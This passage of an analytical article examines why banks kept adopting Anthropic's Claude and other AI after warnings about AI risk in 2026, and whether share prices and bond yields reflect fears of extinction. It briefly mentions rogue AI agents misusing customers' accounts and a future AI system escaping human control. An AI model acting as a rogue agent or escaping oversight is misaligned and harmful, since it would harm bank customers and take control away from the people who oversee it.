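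Tesla cut its 2026 spending plan from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had agreed with Amodei's call. But Tesla also spends heavily on factories and robots, so the cut may have had nothing to do with AI safety.

Anthropic postponed a model to work on safety, but its contract with Microsoft runs to 2033 and it will still owe $44.9 billion.

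## Why did banks keep adopting AI after the warnings?

The new data centres will pay for themselves only if ordinary businesses keep buying AI, and banks were already buying a lot of it. On 14 September, while chip stocks were falling, Bank of America chief executive Brian Moynihan and PNC Financial Services president Mark Wiedman acknowledged the public's alarm about AI and said their banks were working to control the risks (Place, 2026, *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears*). Two weeks later, Place (2026), in *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it*, found the banks "still as enthusiastic as ever".

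### What the banks were using AI for

Anthropic said in November that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 were all its customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). Barclays was using Claude to process about 120,000 client emails a day. At three minutes per email, the same work would take 750 people working eight hours a day.

Barclays also expected half its software developers to be using Anthropic's coding tool by the end of the year, as PYMNTS's *Barclays Accelerates AI Rollout With Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reported on 1 October. BNY had built Claude into its operations. Amalgamated Bank and the technology supplier FIS had a Claude-based agent for investigating possible money laundering. They expected it to cut the time per case by about 98%, which would reduce a five-hour investigation to six minutes.

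Bank of America has given the most detail about costs. Moynihan said in October that 130 to 140 AI projects had cost $400 million and produced $800 million in benefits, and that the bank would double its AI budget in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Société Générale expects AI to provide up to $669 million of the $2.1 billion it plans to save by 2029.

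Banks calculate these benefits themselves, and an hour saved is worth money only if the bank then spends less or earns more. JPMorgan's figures from early 2026 were less impressive than Bank of America's. JPMorgan reported saving $2 billion a year on a $2 billion investment, according to EMARKETER's *Jamie Dimon addresses AI as banks fall victim to scare trade*. If it has to spend that $2 billion every year, it is only breaking even.

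Some of the savings came from employing fewer people. In April, Moynihan said technology had helped Bank of America cut 1,000 positions, about 0.5% of its staff, by not replacing people who left. Four months earlier, he had told the bank's 210,000 employees "you don't have to worry" (Small, 2026, *Bank of America’s CEO Told Employees ‘You Don’t Have to Worry’*). Surjit Chana, a board member at Beneficial State Bank, predicts that a third of bank jobs will be fully automated within three years (American Banker, *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet*).

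### Why a believer might keep using Claude

Amodei was worried about models that the labs might build next, and pacing their development wouldn't take away the models that banks already had, which they were far from fully using. In July, Bank of America had more than 300 approved uses for AI but had fully implemented only 34, according to CIO Dive (2026). More than 200,000 of its employees used AI in some form, but together they typed only about 400,000 prompts a day, roughly two each. The bank could expand its use of AI for years even if no lab ever released a better model.

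Even if Moynihan had read Amodei's essay and believed all of it, giving up AI at Bank of America alone would have left the bank's customers and shareholders in almost exactly as much danger as before. If all of the $400 million the bank spent had gone to Anthropic, it would still be only 0.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest pace. Demand for computing exceeded supply, so another customer would probably have taken what the bank stopped using. The bank would also have given up projects that, by its own figures, bring in $400 million more than they cost.

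Every customer can use the same reasoning to justify buying AI, and their combined spending funds the AI race. If the ten largest banks stopped buying at once, the labs would notice. But no bank would gain by stopping first, and an agreement among them to boycott a supplier could break competition law. None of the three steps in Amodei's plan involves customers using less AI.

A bank that stopped would also have to worry about its rivals. In July, BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, said that how well a company adopts AI would be "the differentiator" in whether it succeeds with the technology (Ni, 2026, *BNY*). Barb Morgan, a technology executive who works with banks, told City AM that lenders consistently ask what their competitors are doing (*AI in banks?*). City AM attributes much of the enthusiasm to fear of missing out. If that is right, widespread adoption is weak evidence that AI is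 profitable for banks, since many of them may be copying one another.

### The agents that banks turned away

Banks did act on one of the fears behind the September warnings, that of rogue AI agents. On JPMorgan's results call of 13 October, an analyst asked whether talk of rogue agents made it harder for banks to use agents. Chief executive Jamie Dimon replied that JPMorgan used agents internally and would continue to, but wouldn't let outside agents in because the risk to customers and the bank was too great (金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026)). "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026)).

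Citigroup, Bank of America and the stockbroker Charles Schwab announced similar rules the same week. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, dozens of times a week. Authorised services could still read customers' balances. Bank of America was working with agent developers on rules about who pays when something goes wrong, so it seems to expect to allow some agents eventually.

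Banks also had a financial reason to keep AI agents out. With the Fed's main rate between 3.75% and 4%, a bank that pays nothing on a $10,000 deposit can earn $375 to $400 a year from it. An agent could eliminate most of that income by moving the customer's idle cash to whichever account paid best. In June, bank executives largely dismissed this threat, according to Banking Dive. By October, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, accepted that the competition was real, and the bank was testing its own cash-moving product, Smart Cash.

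Dimon's concern is still reasonable. If an agent empties a customer's account, the customer will complain to the bank first, and the bank may have to pay. Banks have similar reasons to worry about mistakes by their own AI. Moynihan has emphasised accuracy more than cost savings, and American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* notes that errors in a large bank's code, operations or customer service could be catastrophic.

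| Possible harm | Could a bank avoid it by giving up AI? | What banks did |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own AI makes errors | Yes | Bank of America stressed accuracy |
| A customer's AI agent misuses an account | No, but it can block the agent | Four large firms barred outside agents from moving money |
| Criminals use AI to break in | No | Worked to fix weaknesses faster |
| A future AI system escapes human control | No | Kept adopting AI |

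JPMorgan had also told its workers to think twice about how they used AI, but that was in July, two months before the warnings (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage*, 2026). In early October, bank leaders and academics gave a different warning, that AI can reinforce bad decisions and make people think alike. *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) presents this as a threat to how banks govern themselves. That risk is a good reason to have people check an AI's advice on a loan, but it has little to do with how fast the labs build new models.

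### Hackers and a shared supplier

The authorities had been worried about AI and banks since the spring, when, according to City AM, governments, central banks and lenders held emergency meetings about Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos. The model was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but was less conclusive about whether it was much better at finding them.

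Faster attacks on published flaws are a danger to banks on their own. Suppose criminals used to need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and AI cuts this to three. A bank that takes 30 days to install the fix used to be just in time, but would now be exposed for 27 days. In July, Moynihan said in the interview *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026) that such models changed the amount of work for banks and "how fast you have to take care of that".

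The danger of criminals using AI probably encourages banks to use more of it. Criminals can attack a bank with AI whether or not the bank uses any, and its security staff may need similar tools to find weak points before the criminals do. A warning about dangerous AI can therefore increase sales of AI, as the record rise in cybersecurity shares on 14 September also suggests.

Dependence on a few suppliers is harder to fix. If all ten of the largest banks use Claude, a long outage or serious flaw would hit them on the same day. A government ban, like the temporary one on an Anthropic model earlier in the year, could have the same effect. A bank can reduce this risk by keeping a second lab's model ready. But if Claude failed, many other companies would switch at the same time, and the second lab might not have enough computing capacity for all of them.

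### Banks as lenders and sellers of shares

Banks also make money from the AI boom by financing it. They have lent "enormous sums" to companies building AI infrastructure. Place (2026) warns in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?* that losses on these loans could spread to the rest of the economy.

David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, cited estimates that America's data centres would cost more than $10 trillion through 2032. He expected Goldman to be "in the middle of" raising the money, according to eNCA's *Big US banks report strong earnings and stay bullish on AI* (2026), an AFP report.

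The size of the risk depends on how much of the bill banks cover. If they lent a tenth of Solomon's figure, they would have lent $1 trillion by 2032. A tenth of what the four biggest American cloud and AI spenders planned for 2026 alone is about $73 billion. The loss on $1 trillion of loans would be

loss = $1 trillion × share that defaults × (1 − share recovered).

| Share of loans that default | Share recovered | Loss |
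|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $20 billion |
| 20% | 50% | $100 billion |
| 40% | 30% | $280 billion |

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Wells Fargo together earned $31.6 billion in the third quarter, or about $126 billion a year at that pace. They could easily absorb the first loss. The third loss would exceed two years of their profits, although banks around the world would share it. That loss is also more plausible than it looks, because many of the borrowers depend on the same few labs and could fail together.

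Fees are a smaller and safer source of income. If banks charged an average of 0.5% for selling the $680 billion of AI-linked debt issued by October 2026, they would have earned $3.4 billion. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion according to Landymore, or $107.3 billion according to PYMNTS, so a 1% fee would have brought in $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. These fees would total $4.2 billion to $4.5 billion before costs, about 3.5% of the four banks' yearly profits, and the four had to share them with other banks.

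The fees could matter a good deal to Goldman Sachs, which relies more on this kind of business. A fifth of them would be nearly $900 million, compared with the bank's third-quarter profit of $5.1 billion.

This gives bankers a reason to sound optimistic. A banker who publicly doubted AI would find it harder to sell data-centre bonds, and a lab might choose another bank for its share sale. Solomon and Barnum both said in October that they saw no real loss of momentum. Cloud companies reported record spending later that month, which supported Barnum's remark that "the capex is still getting spent". The two bankers' forecasts for later years deserve more suspicion, because their banks earn more if other people believe them.

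The banks' own use of AI is better evidence of what they think of it, because a bank that overestimates AI loses its own money. But a bank hoping to sell a lab's shares might be reluctant to announce that it had stopped using the lab's model.

The bankers acknowledged some of the risks. JPMorgan's investment-banking fees rose 14% from a year earlier, but activity slowed slightly in the second half of September. The bank blamed market conditions, which by then included the AI selloff and a rise in interest rates. It also tightened its lending standards, citing interest rates and the economy rather than AI. Solomon expected that the amount of borrowing might push up interest rates and make some data centres unviable.

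The International Monetary Fund was more pessimistic, warning on the day JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs reported their results that weaker AI investment or profits "could be a shock that triggers a market correction". Like Michael Barr's warning at the Federal Reserve, this concerned investors' money. A bank could respond by lending less to data-centre builders while still using Claude to answer its email.

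## Can share prices measure a danger to humanity?

Investors who sold chip stocks on 14 September might have believed that AI could kill people or take control away from them, or just that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Amodei's essay gave reasons for both beliefs, but they should affect share prices differently. If AI killed everyone, Alphabet's shareholders would lose as much as Nvidia's. Alphabet rose that day while Nvidia fell, so most sellers were probably thinking about chip orders.

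That doesn't mean investors thought the danger was small. Share prices might hardly have moved even if many of them were afraid.

### A bet that nobody can collect

Suppose a trader is sure that AI will wipe out humanity in 2030 and buys put options that pay if shares collapse. If the trader is right, nobody will be left to pay or collect, and if not, the options will probably expire worthless. The trader can profit only if other investors become frightened before the catastrophe, so the trader has to predict whether they will.

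Many fund managers also hold shares for only a few months. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, it is about 0.25% over the next quarter, and Nvidia's shares typically move nine times as much in a day. In theory a short holding period shouldn't matter, because the next buyer faces the same danger and will pay less for the share. But a manager who expects the next buyer to ignore extinction can ignore it too.

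Investors can price smaller disasters more easily. Amodei feared that rogue agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People would survive such a disaster, claim on their insurance and buy better security software. The record rise in cybersecurity shares on 14 September suggests that investors took this kind of danger seriously.

### Adding extinction to the price of a share

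The formula for a share with steadily growing profits needs only one more term to include a catastrophe:

price = D / (r + h − g)

D is the dividend, the cash the share pays its owner over the next year, and g is its yearly growth rate. The required return, r, is the yearly gain investors would demand if there were no danger of catastrophe. The new term, h, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe after which the share pays nothing.

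The formula follows from what a buyer can expect in a year's time. If there is no catastrophe, the buyer has the dividend and a share worth 1 + g times as much as before. The chance of that is 1 − h, so

price = (1 − h) × (D + (1 + g) × price) / (1 + r).

Solving for the price, and ignoring a few very small terms, gives the shorter formula.

Suppose r − g is 3% and h starts at zero. A share with a $1 dividend then costs $33.33. If investors come to believe there is a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, the price drops about 14%, to $28.57. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 0.6% on 14 September. A rise in h of about 0.02 percentage points, to roughly one chance in 5,500 a year, would explain that drop.

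The same calculation for other prices that day gives very different answers.

| | Change on 14 September | Change in h that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | +0.02 points |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | +0.10 points |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% | +0.19 points |
| Alphabet | +3.06% | −0.09 points |

Shareholders in all these companies face the same chance of extinction, and Alphabet's row would put that chance below zero, which is impossible. Changes in expected profits must explain most of the differences between the companies.

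The formula also leaves out a lot:

- **Timing.** It treats h as the same every year for ever, so 0.5% a year adds up to a 39% chance over a century. If all the danger lay in the next few months, a 0.6% fall would instead match a single 0.6% chance of catastrophe.
- **Benefits.** AI could make companies grow faster as well as endanger people. If g and h both rise by half a point, the price stays the same.
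- **The effect of the warning.** If Amodei persuaded the labs to slow down, both the danger and the growth of profits might shrink. Prices could then fall because people were safer.
- **Survival without control.** People might lose control of AI without dying. Companies could go on making money, but it is unclear who would receive it.
- **Interest rates.** A rise of 0.02 points in r lowers the price exactly as much as the same rise in h. The 10-year Treasury yield rose by that much on the day.

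An investor who fears human extinction also has no safe asset to buy. Cash and government bonds would be as worthless as shares after extinction, so selling shares helps only if the investor spends the proceeds before then.

### Why fear of extinction might raise interest rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect AI to make them very rich don't need to save much either, and may want to borrow. In both cases lenders become scarcer, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise.

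The simplest version of the argument is a textbook equation called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + h + γc

Here ρ measures people's impatience, h is again the yearly chance of extinction, and c is the growth rate of consumption. γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as people get richer. If γ is 2, a one-point rise in h adds one point to the interest rate, and a one-point rise in growth adds two points.

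Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as economic growth above 30% a year. If everyone were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 30%, the equation would add 56 percentage points to interest rates. High rates would therefore suggest that investors expected either extremely fast growth or human extinction, but wouldn't show which.

The evidence that expectations are linked to real interest rates is much better for growth than for extinction. Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasters' surveys from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. For extinction, they rely on research into how the risk of dying affects saving. But a worker who sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2035 still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases, and might not change any plans.

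Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the growth half, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new products, such as treatments that add years to life, people may save more now to afford them later.

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a gauge. Faster growth raises companies' future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them, so even good news about AI could push share prices up or down.

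### What bond yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such beliefs in the bond market. They had circulated a first version in July 2025 under another title. They measured how US government bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their main window ran from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and they also tried 15 days on each side.

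Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed little unusual movement.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that random dates gave a result this strong about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one.

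The result is clearer for releases that brought good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 of the releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases in the first group. The fall remained statistically significant when the researchers dropped any one release from the sample, but not when they dropped certain sets of two or three.

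This is the opposite of what the interest-rate argument seems to predict, since faster AI progress should bring both wealth and catastrophe closer. In a simple model, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

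Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 percentage points. For the yearly chance to fall that much, it would have to start at 2.93% or more, which would be at least a one-in-four chance over ten years. Investors in 2022 probably didn't believe the risk was that high. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

They also tested whether the chance of extinction could explain all of the price changes. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that pay out on the same day would be equally worthless after extinction. If only the chance of extinction changed, the ratio of their prices should stay constant. For longer-term bonds the ratio moved, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expectations of inflation.

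### Other reasons for yields to fall

Other economists have responded with several reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. In a model by Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds may end up poorer, so they save more.

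A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite result. In its model, people's share of the income from AI depends on how wealthy they are when transformative AI arrives, so they compete for wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates. Expecting transformative AI can therefore raise or lower rates, depending on who gains from it.

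In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. But if AI news made the debt safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did.

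Bond yields are also hard to interpret because fear of a disaster that people would survive makes safe bonds more attractive, which lowers their yields. A fall in yields could therefore mean that investors are less afraid of extinction, or more afraid of a disaster that would leave them short of money.

The results also depend on which AI models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open release, and the combined effect of open and closed releases was hard to distinguish from zero. But Andrews and Farboodi report that their results barely change when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open-weight models. It is too early to treat falling yields as an established response to AI progress.

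### Inflation-protected bonds on 14 September

The payments on inflation-protected Treasury bonds, known as TIPS, rise with consumer prices, so their yield directly measures the real interest rate. On the morning of 14 September the 10-year TIPS yield reached 2.622%, the highest since 2008, according to Eastmoney's *美国10年期通胀保值国债（TIPS）收益率触及2.622% 为2008年以来最高* (2026).

Even if the interest-rate argument is right, that record need not reflect fear of extinction, because real yields had been rising for months and were already so high that a small rise could set a record. The monthly average for 10-year TIPS rose from 2.04% in May to 2.40% in August (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). In July, the government sold 10-year TIPS at the highest yield of any 10-year TIPS auction since October 2008 (Enna, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield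 of 2.438%*, 2026). In August, it sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest since 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

The usual explanation for high yields that week was inflation, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Treasury yields soar to almost 5% on inflation fears* the day before Amodei's essay. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in the ordinary 10-year yield since late February was in real yields. Expectations of higher prices alone wouldn't raise real yields, but they would rise if investors expected the Federal Reserve to fight inflation with higher rates. Heavy borrowing for data centres would also raise them, even if no lender expected AI to bring doom or 30% growth.

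Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases because other news affects yields on any single date, and averaging over many dates cancels out much of it. For the warnings, researchers have only one date. A six-week window around it would include the Fed's rate rise and the start of the October slide in chip stocks. Theory also doesn't predict a direction, because Amodei both warned that AI was getting more dangerous and proposed slowing it down.

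Real yields kept rising as chip stocks recovered. The US government sold more 10-year TIPS on 17 September at a yield of 2.653% (Yang, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*). By 19 November the yield had risen to 2.88% (Federal Reserve, *H.15 Selected Interest Rates*, 2026).

### Is the market's calm reassuring?

Some economists think investors would have noticed if a catastrophe were close. Prices combine the knowledge of millions of people, each of whom can make money by correcting a mistake. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time, or markets were badly wrong.

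This argument partly avoids the problem that nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. Someone who expects to die in 2030 can borrow now and enjoy spending the money before then. If enough people did that, interest rates would rise.

Bond yields can rule out a widespread belief that extinction is very likely, but smaller risks are much harder to rule out. If investors generally expected a 10% yearly chance of extinction, the Ramsey rule would put real rates at 10% or more, and they were far below that in November. If the whole 2.88% yield came from fear of extinction, it would imply a 25% chance over ten years. That estimate is far too high, because impatience and expected growth also raise yields. With no impatience, γ at 2 and expected growth of 1%, the yield is still consistent with a yearly chance of 0.88%, or about 8% over ten years.

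These figures also describe only what investors believe. For prices to reflect the actual danger, people who understand it have to trade on what they know, and they may not have enough money to move prices. If 10,000 frightened AI researchers each borrowed and spent $1 million, the total would be $10 billion, about 0.03% of the roughly $32 trillion of US government debt. Other investors might follow them, but bond traders can't take into account the best evidence, which is often inside the labs, like the data that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

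The more likely investors are to react to a real danger, the more reassuring their calm is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe soon, and that markets would be calm 95% of the time if there were no danger. Calm markets should lower that person's estimate to about 7% if investors would notice a real danger 70% of the time, but only to about 17% if they would notice it 20% of the time.
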